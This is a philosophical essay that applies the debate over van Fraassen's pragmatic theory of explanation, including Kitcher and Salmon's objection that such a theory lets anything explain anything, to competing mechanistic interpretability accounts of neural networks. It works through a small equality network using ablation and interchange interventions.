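# The objection that pragmatic theories of explanation make explanation arbitrary, applied to neural network interpretability

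## Why-questions and mechanistic accounts of neural networks

On a pragmatic theory of explanation, to explain something is to answer a question, and the question's context determines which facts are relevant. Bas van Fraassen (1980) gave the view its best-known form. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that such a theory lets anything explain anything unless something restricts relevance. Their objection now bears on mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers study the internals of trained neural networks to work out which algorithm each one runs.

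Researchers do not always agree on how a model produces its answers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three language models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They argue that the models represent each number as a point on a helix, with one coordinate that grows with the number and others that cycle with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, like the hands of a clock. The models then combine the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b and read the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had studied the same three models and concluded that they follow no definite algorithm and instead use a collection of rules of thumb, implemented by particular neurons.

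Each account could satisfy a different audience. A mathematician who wonders how a text predictor can add at all may find the helix a complete answer. An engineer who wants to know why GPT-J, one of the three models, gets about a fifth of the sums wrong may learn more from a list of neurons and their rules. Even if both are satisfied, it remains unclear whether either account is right about the network, and what would make it right.

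A similar split arose over a much smaller network, which had learned to multiply the elements of a finite group (for instance the 120 ways of reordering five objects, any two of which combine into another). According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network turns each element into a matrix and computes the matrix of the product. According to *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), it works with cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identified structure that both accounts had missed and used it to bring them closer together. Rival accounts may also each be true of different parts of one model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) favours rules of thumb as the better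 account of its models' behaviour, but acknowledges that exact computation may also occur.

### An explanation as an answer

The wording of a why-question leaves part of its meaning to context. In van Fraassen's example, "Why is this conductor warped?", the speaker may be asking why this conductor warped rather than that one, or why it warped rather than kept its shape. The speaker may also want to know what events led to the warping, what standing conditions made it possible, or what purpose a warped conductor serves in a power station. Once context has settled what is being asked, van Fraassen writes the question as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

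P is the topic, the proposition that the speaker takes for granted and wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, and a proposition A is relevant to the question exactly when A bears R to the topic and its contrast class. Relevance depends on both because the same topic can call for different reasons when the contrast class differs. Eve's offer of an apple is relevant to why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, but someone asking why he ate it rather than refused it might want to know his motives.

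A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false and that A is true. The word "because" adds only that A bears the relevance relation R to the topic P and the contrast class X. This claim involves causes or laws only if R does. Van Fraassen allows that even a witch's spell may be relevant to a request for the events leading up to the warping, though whether it is a good answer is a separate question.

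A why-question therefore presupposes that its topic is true, that nothing else in its contrast class is true, and that at least one true proposition stands in the relevance relation R to the topic and contrast class. If two copies of a network both gave a wrong answer, it makes no sense to ask why one did rather than the other. Whether a question arises in a context depends on K, the body of theory and fact accepted there. K must imply that the topic is the only true member of its contrast class, and must not rule out every relevant answer.

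Van Fraassen then grades answers in three ways, though he is less confident in this part of the theory. He first considers how probable A is given K, and rejects the answer if K implies that A is false. He next considers how far A favours the topic over its rivals. This step must leave out the knowledge that the topic is true, since otherwise the topic's probability would already be 1 and no answer could raise it. It therefore uses only a part of K, written K(Q), and which part depends on context. If K(Q) and A together imply the topic and exclude the rivals, A gets the highest grade. Otherwise, the grade depends on the topic's odds against its closest rivals. In his example, the topic and nine rivals each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the topic to 0.09 but lowers every rival to about 0.00001. The answer favours the topic even though it makes the topic less probable,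 because the topic is now far more probable than any rival.

The last grade compares A with other possible answers. Another answer may be more probable, favour the topic more, or make A irrelevant. Suppose a university admits women at a lower rate than men, so that "Janet is a woman" seems to explain why it rejected Janet. Suppose also that each department admits the two sexes at about the same rate, and that women tend to apply to the departments that admit a smaller share of applicants. Then "Janet applied in history" screens her sex off from the outcome, meaning that once we know her department, her sex no longer helps explain the rejection. Van Fraassen gives no formula for combining the three grades and doubts that one would be useful.

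Context thus fixes the question, the background and which part of that background is used to evaluate answers, which is why van Fraassen calls explanation "a three-term relation, between theory, fact, and context". *Explanation from Specification* (2020) applies his triple to explanations of AI systems and leaves the relevance relation R as open as he did. R need not be causal or logical, and it involves no notion of truth.

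### Two senses of "pragmatic"

The word "pragmatic" can mislead here because interpretability researchers mostly use it in a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* distinguishes two meanings. In the first, a consideration is pragmatic if it concerns usefulness for some practical goal. Carl Hempel's theory, on which explaining an event means deriving it from laws and initial conditions, is pragmatic in this sense because such a derivation can also be used to predict events, though the theory makes no reference to who is asking. In the second, a theory is pragmatic if whether something counts as an explanation depends on the interests, beliefs and situation of an audience. Van Fraassen's theory fits the second sense, although he argues for it partly on the grounds that explanation belongs to the application of science, which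 is a point about usefulness.

In late 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", by which it meant interpretability that is useful. The team now picks problems it thinks matter for safety and measures progress on test tasks that stand in for them. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points to a case in which a simple method of steering a model's activations worked better than more complex ones. Whether a method steers a model is a matter of fact that does not depend on who hears the result.

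However, usefulness does not settle the puzzle about the two accounts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pragmatist stance on which a circuit that permits reliable intervention is valuable even if nobody can prove that it reflects the model's "true" computation. Two incompatible accounts could both be valuable in this way. The paper also warns that undisciplined pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness, and that success on easy stand-in tasks can hide harder questions about generalisation.

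For the audience-relative sense, it matters a great deal whether people's interests affect only what they want explained or also whether a given account explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no traditional theory has trouble with the first. Trouble would arise only if whether an account explains something still depended on people's interests after that thing had been fully specified. The mathematician and the engineer may have asked different questions, in which case their accounts need not compete. The accounts do compete if both answer the question of which algorithm this network runs on these inputs. It is easier to see what such an answer means with a network small enough to work through by hand.

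### A network and an algorithm for the same task

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, built one for a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of items. The question is whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, matches the relation within the second. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

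- B1 is 1 if x1 equals x2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if x3 equals x4, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm is a causal model, which is to say a set of variables together with a rule for each one that fixes its value from the values of others. A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are the activations of its units and its rules come from the weights. In the equality network, four inputs feed a hidden layer of four units, then a second hidden layer of four units, then one output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The first hidden layer computes

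h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero, and their sum is the size of the difference between x1 and x2. The same goes for h3, h4 and the second pair. The second hidden layer computes

g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), g3 = h1 + h2, g4 = h3 + h4,

and the output is y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4). If every input is 0 or 1, then y is 0.01 when exactly one of the pairs differs, and 0 in all other cases. An output of 0 therefore means "match", and anything above 0 means "no match".

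The minus signs before 0.99 are essential, though these weights may appear in print without them. For the input (1,0,1,0), both pairs differ and the correct verdict is "match", but plus signs would give 1.98. The general formula for such a network in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also subtracts both terms.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule, and lets everything downstream run as normal. The crudest kind is ablation, which removes a component to see whether the behaviour disappears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents ablation as the test of whether the component is necessary. Ablation helps find a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) formally define a circuit as a piece of the network's graph with at least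 one path from input to output. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, gives a different result from the whole network.

Cutting g2 out of the equality network makes the verdict wrong on the four inputs where only the second pair differs, so the circuit error is 4 out of 16, or 0.25. Restoring g2 and cutting g3 and g4 instead raises the output on mismatched inputs from 0.01 to 1 but leaves all sixteen verdicts unchanged, so the circuit error is 0 if we compare only verdicts. But g3 and g4 matter for other inputs. On the input (2,0,1,0), both pairs differ, by 2 and by 1, so the right verdict is "match". The whole network gives that verdict, but the circuit without g3 and g4 outputs 1, for "no match". Which part of the network is responsible for the behaviour therefore depends on the range of inputs considered, and somebody has to choose that range.

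A circuit also does not specify what its units compute. For Méloux and colleagues, a full mechanistic explanation has a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the correspondence between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this correspondence the alignment map in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The equality network has a short alignment map. The pair (h1, h2) stands for B1, which is 1 when h1 equals h2 (this happens only when both are 0) and 0 otherwise. The pair (h3, h4) stands for B2 in the same way. The output stands for C, which is 1 when y is 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. Trained networks are rarely this simple because they spread a variable over many units. Researchers usually begin by re-describing a whole layer with an invertible map such as a rotation.

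### Testing the account by swapping activations

So far the account says only that certain activations can go by certain names. What gives it content is causal abstraction, the requirement that interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network have the same effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard state it as an equation:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

The map τ translates states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is a causal abstraction of L if two procedures give the same result for every permitted intervention i. The first is to carry out i on L, run the network, and translate the resulting state with τ. The second is to translate i with ω and carry out the translated intervention on H.

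The usual test is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on a base input but gives some of its units the values they have when the network runs on a different input, the source. For example, if the base is (1,1,1,0) and the source is (1,0,0,0), we can replace the values of the first hidden pair, h1 and h2, in the base run with their values from the source run.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Verdict |
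|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,1,0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no match |
| Source (1,0,0,0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no match |
| Base with h1, h2 from source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | match |

In the last run the output unit receives 0 + 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. The algorithm predicts this. B1 is 0 in the source run because 1 and 0 differ, and B2 is 0 in the base run for the same reason. The source's B1 and the base's B2 are therefore equal, so C is 1. The result is striking because neither input on its own produces "match". Someone who thought that h1 and h2 carry the network's final output would have expected the swap to change nothing.

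Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources give 256 swaps of the first hidden pair. The output matches the prediction in all of them, because the second hidden layer responds only to the sums h1 + h2 and h3 + h4, so the account's IIA is 1. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that when base and source are the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on inputs and outputs. Only swaps between different inputs therefore test the claim about the network's internals.

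A false account could keep the same algorithm but claim that h1 alone represents B1. Ordinary behaviour would not count against this account, since the algorithm still gives the right verdict on every input, but swaps would. The unit h1 responds when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0 but not when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, so swapping h1 alone often fails to transfer the relation. The first pair has four possible values in the base and four in the source, and the account's prediction holds in 11 of the 16 combinations, an IIA of about 0.69.

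That single figure does not show that all five failures involve a first pair of (0,1), in the base or in the source. If the test leaves out such inputs, the false account gets a perfect score of 1. For this kind of problem, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting the inputs into groups within which swaps come out as predicted, then using the borders between the groups to improve the account. Here the border would identify the missing unit, h2.

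Nobody can run every possible swap on a language model, so researchers test a sample. Kantamneni and Tegmark used 100 pairs of prompts. They moved the activation for a number from one sum into another and measured how much the score of the first sum's answer rose. At the best layer, the complete activation raised it by 8.34, and their fitted helix, used in its place, raised it by 7.21. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the information in the helix when it adds. It does not by itself decide between their account and the rules of thumb, because the two also differ on what later neurons do with that information. For those layers, Kantamneni and Tegmark rely on further swaps and fits.

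An account that passes such tests also answers why-questions, and van Fraassen's criteria for grading answers apply to it. One such question is why the equality network produced a positive output rather than 0 on (1,1,1,0). If the background knowledge K(Q) treats all sixteen inputs as equally likely, the odds of a positive output start at one to one. "Because the second pair differs" leaves those odds unchanged. "Because the first pair is the same and the second differs" makes the positive output certain, so it gets the highest grade for favouring the topic. "Because the input was (1,1,1,0)" and "because the first hidden layer held 0, 0, 1, 0" get the same grade for the same reason. Screening off does not distinguish these three answers, since each already fixes the output. Van Fraassen accepts that equally good answers may screen one another off in a deterministic process.

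The choice between these answers depends on the relevance relation, R. Someone who wants the steps of the algorithm will accept the answer about the pairs, and someone debugging the weights will prefer the one about the hidden layer. A questioner could build causal abstraction into R by accepting only answers that cite variables whose swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts, but nothing in the triple requires this.

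## The argument that anything can explain anything, and the reply that science limits relevance

Van Fraassen's triple does not restrict R, the relation a fact must bear to the topic and its contrast class to count as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argued that this gap commits him to an "anything goes" theory of explanation. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon recalls studying the theory for five years without noticing the gap, which came out only in a discussion with Kitcher. He thinks van Fraassen's informal remarks hid the problem, because several of them tie explanation to accepted science while the formal definitions do not. Both men restated the argument in essays for *Scientific Explanation* (1989), which they edited together.

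### An explanation from any two truths

In formal logic, a relation is a set of ordered pairs. "Taller than", for example, is the set of all pairs whose first member is taller than the second. The pairs don't need to have anything in common, so a random set of pairs is also a relation, as is a set containing only one pair. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Kitcher uses a single-pair relation to make any truth A the answer to "Why B?" for any other truth B.

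Suppose that B is "the equality network gave a positive output on (1,1,1,0)" and that A is "the Danube flows into the Black Sea".

1. Put B in a contrast class X with one or more falsehoods. Kitcher uses the negation of B. Here the falsehood can be "the equality network gave an output of 0 on (1,1,1,0)".
2. Let R be the set {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}. Its only member pairs the fact about the Danube with the topic and its contrast class.
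3. Check the presuppositions. B is true, everything else in X is false, and at least one truth, namely A, bears R to ⟨B, X⟩.
4. Check that the question arises. The background knowledge K implies that B is the only truth in X, and K does not rule out A.
5. Give the answer: "The output was positive rather than 0 because the Danube flows into the Black Sea." This is a direct answer, since A bears R to the topic and contrast class.

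Nothing else bears R to ⟨B, X⟩, so the fact about the Danube is the only relevant answer. The same steps can also make the network's output explain the course of the Danube. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* says that most models of explanation assume claims can be true and well supported and still fail to explain, but under this construction every truth explains every other, given a suitable question.

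A relevant answer need not be a good one, and van Fraassen might hope that his three grades would rule out answers like this. The Danube answer does well on two of them. It is certain, since K implies that the river flows into the Black Sea, and it has no relevant rivals. It fails only at favouring the topic, since learning about the river does not change the odds of a positive output.

However, Salmon reports that he and Kitcher also proved a stronger result, that any truth can be an indispensable part of an answer that gets the highest marks. One way to build such an answer is to add a conditional, as in A*, "the Danube flows into the Black Sea, and if it does, the network's output was positive". Logicians count a conditional as true unless its first part is true and its second part false, so this one is true, and so is A*. The two halves of A* together imply that the output was positive,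 so A* gets the top mark for favouring. The claim about the river is indispensable as long as K(Q), the part of K used for this grade, does not already mention the river, because the conditional alone does not imply a positive output. If R holds only between A* and ⟨B, X⟩, the answer again has no competitors.

The conditional is a cheat because nobody would believe it without knowing the output. The grades don't reflect this because they are based on two different bodies of knowledge. The probability of A* depends on K, which includes the output and makes A* certain, but how far A* favours the topic depends on K(Q), which excludes the output. We accept the answer because we know the output, then give it credit for implying the output.

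### Kennedy's death and the planets

Kitcher and Salmon's main example may seem less contrived than a single-pair relation, because it uses a relation that many people have believed in. The question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. In Salmon's version, the contrast class contains 366 alternatives, one for each date in 1963 and one for Kennedy surviving the year. The relevance relation is astral influence. The answer is a true description of the positions of the sun, moon, planets and stars when Kennedy was born, and the person who gives it has an astrological theory that implies he would die on that day.

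Salmon gives this answer the highest possible rating. Astronomical records leave no practical doubt about the positions, so the answer is as probable as an answer can be. The astrologer works after the event and can derive the right date with enough ingenuity, so the answer strongly favours the topic. No other fact can supersede it, since astrologers believe that the sky at birth chiefly determines a person's fate.

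The mark for favouring can be challenged because it depends on whose background knowledge we use. If K(Q) contains only present-day science, the positions of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth do not change the probabilities of the 366 alternatives. Salmon replies that a theory built on context naturally uses personal probabilities, and that a sincere believer in astrology who learned the positions would shift those probabilities sharply towards 22 November. The example therefore shows that we cannot use the grades to criticise an astrologer who reasons from astrological beliefs. The Danube construction does not need this appeal to an astrologer's beliefs, because it gets full marks from true beliefs alone.

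### The tower and the shadow

Kitcher and Salmon also dispute what van Fraassen regarded as one of his theory's main successes, its treatment of asymmetry. A tower's height and the sun's elevation explain the length of its shadow, but the shadow's length and the sun's elevation do not seem to explain the tower's height. The height h, the shadow's length l and the sun's elevation α are related by l = h / tan α, so we can calculate either length from the other. With the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, for example, a 175-foot tower casts a shadow of about 992 feet. On Hempel's theory, it is hard to say why only one of these derivations explains.

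Van Fraassen answers that the asymmetry comes from context and that a change of context can reverse it. In his story, a visitor asks his host, a chevalier, about a tower whose shadow falls across the terrace. The chevalier replies that he built it in 1930 where an ancestor is said to have greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. A servant later gives the visitor a more accurate account. The chevalier had killed a maid on that spot, and he vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he had first told her he loved her. The tower had to be that high for its shadow to reach the terrace. In this context, van Fraassen argues, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

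Salmon objects that the chevalier's earlier desire for a shadow of that length explains the height, and he denies that effects can explain their causes, even where people act on purpose. Kitcher adds that a complete answer would derive the height from the builder's plans, their success and the building's stability. The length of the shadow helps only because it is evidence about the plans. The original puzzle was why deriving the height from the shadow, the sun and the laws of optics does not explain it, and the story gives no context in which it does.

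*The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani 2016) defends van Fraassen but concedes that he reinterpreted the asymmetry problem instead of solving it in the form it took for Hempel. Cani also holds that the chevalier's and the servant's answers both rely on causes. If so, it is hard to see how the story could show that the asymmetry comes from context rather than from the order of causes, since the shadow matters only because the chevalier wanted it before the tower existed.

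### The dilemma

Salmon thinks it natural to repair the theory by adding the presupposition "R is a relevance relation" to every why-question. It is hard to say which relations qualify. Logical deducibility is not enough, because "Horace is bald" follows from "Horace is on the Greenbury School Board" and "all members of the board are bald", but these premises do not explain his baldness. Hempel required at least one law among the premises, which excludes this example only if we can tell laws from accidental generalisations.

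Even then, irrelevant facts can satisfy the requirement. Kitcher cites a magician who casts a spell on some table salt. "All hexed salt dissolves in water" looks like a law, and it implies that this sample will dissolve, but the spell has nothing to do with why it dissolves. The derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow satisfies the requirement too.

Salmon once thought that the key relation was statistical relevance, meaning that a fact changes the probability of the outcome. But the outcome is already known, so this relation is no use without something like K(Q). Salmon says that deciding what K(Q) should contain is the same problem Hempel faced when he tried to say which facts a statistical explanation must take into account.

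Van Fraassen therefore has two options, and Kitcher and Salmon think he cannot accept either. If he leaves the relevance relation R unrestricted, anything can explain anything. If he restricts R enough to prevent this, he has to accept that theories can have an objective virtue other than saving the phenomena (agreeing with everything we can observe).

The second option would be hard for van Fraassen to accept because of his wider philosophy of science, constructive empiricism. On this view, accepting a theory means believing that it is right about observable things, while suspending judgement about atoms and anything else we cannot observe. If two theories fit every possible observation but only one identified the relations that really explain, that theory would be objectively better in a way that no observation could reveal. Van Fraassen denies that explanatory power is a merit of this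 kind. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of his 1980 book, he says that praising a theory's explanatory power does not credit it with features that make it more likely to be true or to fit what we observe. He considers whatever explanation adds to a theory's other merits to be pragmatic.

### The reply that accepted science comes first

Van Fraassen's defenders answer that he had already restricted the relevance relation R. In the book that introduced the theory, he wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context then picks the explanatory factors from among the scientifically relevant ones. Alan Richardson drew attention to this passage in a 1992 conference paper and then in *Explanation* (1995). Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, built on Richardson's reply. On their account, accepted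 theories first limit which factors could be relevant, and the questioner's interests then narrow these down.

On this reading, van Fraassen would refuse the question about Kennedy. Astrology is not an accepted scientific theory, so astral influence cannot serve as a relevance relation. Lloyd and Anderson accuse Kitcher and Salmon of a basic logical error in working out how highly the astrological answer would score when everyone agrees that the question deserves no answer. Kitcher and Salmon had quoted most of the crucial passage, but they treated it as a test for answers rather than for questions.

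Cani goes further and says that the question cannot arise, because the background knowledge K contains no astrological theory. But under van Fraassen's formal test, a question fails to arise for lack of an answer only if K *implies* that nothing true bears R to the topic, and K can lack a theory of astral influence without implying that. Lloyd and Anderson recognize this difficulty and allow that a question may arise even though science provides no answer to it. In that case, a direct answer would still be out of place if the questioner wanted a scientific explanation.

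Many scientists would say that present-day science implies that the positions of the planets at a person's birth have no influence on the date of death. If it does, the formal test is enough to reject the question about Kennedy. No scientific discovery could show that the relation in the Danube question is empty, because it was defined by listing its one member, so the formal test is not enough to reject that question. The defence can exclude the relation only if van Fraassen's informal remark works as a rule about R itself. Richardson reads the remark this way in a passage that Cani quotes, saying that R must come from the factors that the shared theories make relevant, which "disallows Kitcher and Salmon's silly relations".

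The rule must also specify which outcomes each factor is relevant to. The course of the Danube is a legitimate scientific factor in a question about the salt content of the Black Sea. A bare list of scientific facts would therefore again allow the river's course in an explanation of the network's output, so van Fraassen needs a list that links factors to outcomes.

With such a rule, the theory escapes the charge that anything can explain anything. Whether it also avoids appealing to an objective virtue beyond fitting the phenomena depends on what "objective" means. Lloyd and Anderson say that a relation is objective, in the only sense the practice of explanation needs, if our scientific theories mark it as objective. A constructive empiricist can use the relations marked this way just as she uses the rest of an accepted theory, without believing that they describe anything unobservable. Cani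 likewise leaves the definition of relevance to scientists rather than philosophers, and adds that realists can adopt van Fraassen's framework too. For example, Ernest Rutherford explained how alpha particles scatter by describing the atomic nucleus. His colleagues' shared beliefs led them to look for an answer in the structure of matter, but his claim about the nucleus was still a claim about the world.

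The two sides agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Kitcher and Salmon also rejected the question about Kennedy because astral influence is not a relevance relation according to twentieth-century science. In a passage that Lloyd and Anderson quote, they suggested that the genuine relevance relations may vary with the branch of science and its stage of development. The two sides disagree about what makes the rejection correct. Van Fraassen's defenders think it is enough that accepted theories exclude astral influence, while Kitcher and Salmon also require that those theories be right to exclude it.

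The reply makes van Fraassen's theory less pragmatic than it first appeared, since the audience no longer decides what could count as relevant. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Peter Achinstein argued for different reasons that the theory is not genuinely pragmatic, and he offered a rival that he thought was. In Achinstein's theory, explaining is a speech act, in which a person says something with the intention of making a matter understandable. Salmon thinks this theory has the same gap, because it does not specify what connects an explanation to the thing it explains. If Nero fiddled because he was happy, for example, his happiness must be connected to the fiddling in a way that Caesar's assassination is not.

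### What accepted science leaves open

The obvious rejoinder is that this defence leaves current science to solve the problem of relevance, and scientific theories often do not specify what explains what. The laws of optics connect the height of a tower, the length of its shadow and the elevation of the sun, and they treat all three alike. All three are scientifically relevant, so van Fraassen's rule does not prevent the shadow from explaining the height. A defender can reply that accepted science includes the causal knowledge that raising a tower lengthens its shadow. But then the causal knowledge determines which explains which, and this is close to what Salmon had already argued. He called van Fraassen's theory the best account so far of the pragmatics of explanation, but insisted that it does not avoid the old problems about laws and causes.

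A different difficulty arises when scientists disagree. Lloyd and Anderson discuss such a case themselves. Bill, Dick and Jane are looking at the results of a study of smoking and lung cancer. In one group, only one subject developed the disease, and Bill asks why that subject did rather than any of the others, with smoking history as the relevance relation. Jane belongs to a scientific community whose biomedical theory counts smoking as a factor. She answers that the subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick declares that he firmly believes smoking to be irrelevant. (The words "I firmly believe" are a quotation from Salmon, who used them to dismiss astral influence.)

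Whether Dick may reject the question depends on his reasons. If he relies on a tarot reader, the question still arises, and he can at most admit that he cannot answer it from his scientific theories. But if he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking does not matter, he may justifiably reject the question, just as Jane may justifiably answer it. Lloyd and Anderson present this as a virtue, because communities with different theories do accept different requests for explanation.

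But Bill wanted to know why the subject got cancer. One colleague properly tells him that it was the smoking, another properly tells him that the question is mistaken, and he cannot use the theory to choose between them. Lloyd and Anderson would leave that choice to further scientific work. They argue that we can find out which relations are objective only through our scientific theories, so a philosophical account of explanation should not claim to settle what scientists have not.

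This seems right as advice to Bill, but it does not make Dick's and Jane's explanations equally correct. The same problem arises when a whole community agrees on a false theory. Cani accepts that astral influence is a relevant relation in the explanations of people who regard an astrological theory as valid, and he sees no difficulty in this. Salmon's objection is that those people would be wrong about why Kennedy died.

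### The ideal explanatory text

Salmon used an idea from Peter Railton to keep van Fraassen's insights about context without giving up this point. Railton had been working on how to explain improbable events, and his example is the decay of a uranium-238 nucleus. Such a nucleus lasts billions of years on average, so the probability that it will emit an alpha particle in any short interval is tiny. Railton's explanation of a decay first derives this probability from the quantum theory of how particles tunnel out of a nucleus. It then applies the probability to the nucleus in question and adds that the nucleus did decay. The decay remains improbable, but we know the mechanism that made it possible.

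Hardly anyone gives explanations this complete. In 1981 Railton therefore distinguished an "ideal explanatory text" from "explanatory information". The ideal text for an event sets out every causal and lawful connection that bears on it, including all the mechanisms, at every level from subatomic particles upwards. A statement carries explanatory information to the extent that it would help someone who did not know the text answer questions about its contents. Explanations can therefore be more or less explanatory, ranging from statements that carry no such information to the complete text.

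No scientist will write out such a text. According to Railton, the real ideal is to be able to produce any part of it on demand, and different specialists work on different parts. A chemist may not care where the substances on the bench came from, a cosmologist may care only about their origin, and a geologist may want to know how they spread over the earth's surface.

Salmon uses the ideal text to separate relevance from salience, which van Fraassen's R combines. "Relevance is a matter of objective fact", he writes, and a fact is relevant if it belongs in the ideal text. Salience depends on what people care about, and it determines which part of the text someone should be told. A good explanation for a particular audience can leave out almost everything in the text, but whatever it includes must match something there. The astrological account of Kennedy's death fails because the text does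 not include the positions of the planets at his birth, even if an astrologer cares about them.

The mathematician and the engineer who want different accounts of how a language model adds may well find different things salient. Salmon's view allows each of them a different answer, provided that both answers come from the same text. If the text for the model's sums contains the helix but no set of rules of thumb, an engineer who is given the rules has been misinformed, even if she finds them more helpful. The lowest level of that text is unusually easy to obtain, since researchers can read off every weight and activation, so the disagreement is over what the higher levels contain.

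Kitcher fits Railton's idea into van Fraassen's framework. For each topic and contrast class, there is an ideal why-question whose answer is the relevant ideal text. An everyday why-question is genuine in a context if some answer to it would give people in that context information about the ideal answer. On the causal version, the ideal answer A* contains all and only the causal information relevant to the truth of the topic and the falsity of its rivals. The questioner can't change A* but is free to set a further condition, such as that the answer concern the builder's intentions. An ordinary answer must meet that condition, follow logically from A*, and not be a mere truth of logic.

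This also lets Kitcher explain how the accepted questions of a science can change while the underlying standard stays the same. Before Darwin, biologists could explain a trait by its benefits to the organism because they took those benefits as evidence of a creator's intentions. After Darwin, they could still do so because they now took the benefits as evidence of selection pressures. Scientists in fields with neither a designer nor a selection process to appeal to gave up such explanations. In every case, the ideal answer was a history of causes. Kitcher admits that he has no strong reason to think a single ideal underlies all of science, but he thinks the idea is worth pursuing until it fails.

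Lloyd and Anderson claim that none of this makes any difference in practice. Nobody can look up the ideal text, so we have to rely on the best theories we have when we decide whether to accept a request for an explanation, give one, or judge how good it is. When Salmon says that astral influence is missing from the text for Kennedy's death, his only evidence is that accepted science has no place for it, which is the reason van Fraassen would give. Railton himself acknowledged that we often cannot say how much explanatory information a statement carries, because we do not fully know what the text looks like.

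In their view, the remaining disagreement is about objectivity, and people bring it with them to the theory of explanation. The ideal text could be part of the theories that a community now accepts, part of those it would reach at the end of inquiry, or something that exists whatever anyone comes to believe. A realist may ask what makes an explanation correct and answer by pointing to the text, but a constructive empiricist will treat this as one more why-question to reject. Railton (1989) described something similar in an earlier stage of the debate over realism, when each side could use the notion of explanation for its own purposes because there was no agreed account of it.

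Lloyd and Anderson are persuasive about the three activities, but they leave out what makes an explanation wrong, which matters to the original objection. A community with a false theory may accept, give and judge explanations exactly as it should, given what it knows. Salmon can still say that its explanations are wrong and what they are wrong about, because the ideal text defines what counts as a mistake, even though it doesn't help anyone detect one. Van Fraassen's defenders can say only that other people, or the same people later, would reject those explanations.

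### Several relevance relations without a choice by context

Van Fraassen and Salmon agree that context selects something. For van Fraassen it selects the relevance relation, and for Salmon it selects which part of the text to pass on. Some later work questions whether context selects a relevance relation at all. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) argues against the view, which it calls "enticing", that the truth of an explanation depends on a relevance relation and a contrast that are both supplied by context.

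*Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation* (2018) shows how to combine pluralism, the view that there are many relations of explanatory relevance, with invariantism, the view that context plays no substantial part in determining what genuinely explains. The two seem to conflict, because if there are many relations, something has to determine which one applies. The paper proposes that we always explain a contrast, and that contrasts come in types. Its example is an old debate between natural theologians and defenders of natural selection over the structure of the honeycomb.

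This suggests that R, the relevance relation in van Fraassen's triple, is no longer a free choice. It follows from P, the other members of X, and the type of contrast between them. The speaker's situation still helps us work out which question the words express, but it doesn't otherwise affect what answers that question. Someone who asked why the equality network's output was positive rather than 0 could not then add that only facts about the Danube would count.

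Pluralism alone does not settle which relation goes with which type of contrast. Van Fraassen's defenders expect accepted science to settle this, so their reply works only if the person who asks and the person who answers share a body of theory. For the topic and contrast in question, that theory must specify which factors bear on the outcome and in which direction, regardless of either person's interests. Twentieth-century science met this condition well enough to rule out explaining Kennedy's death by the planets. The condition is not met in the dispute between Dick and Jane as long as each has their own scientific theory to rely on, and researchers in a field as young as mechanistic interpretability cannot assume that it is met.

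## What the audience decides in audience-relative accounts of network explanation

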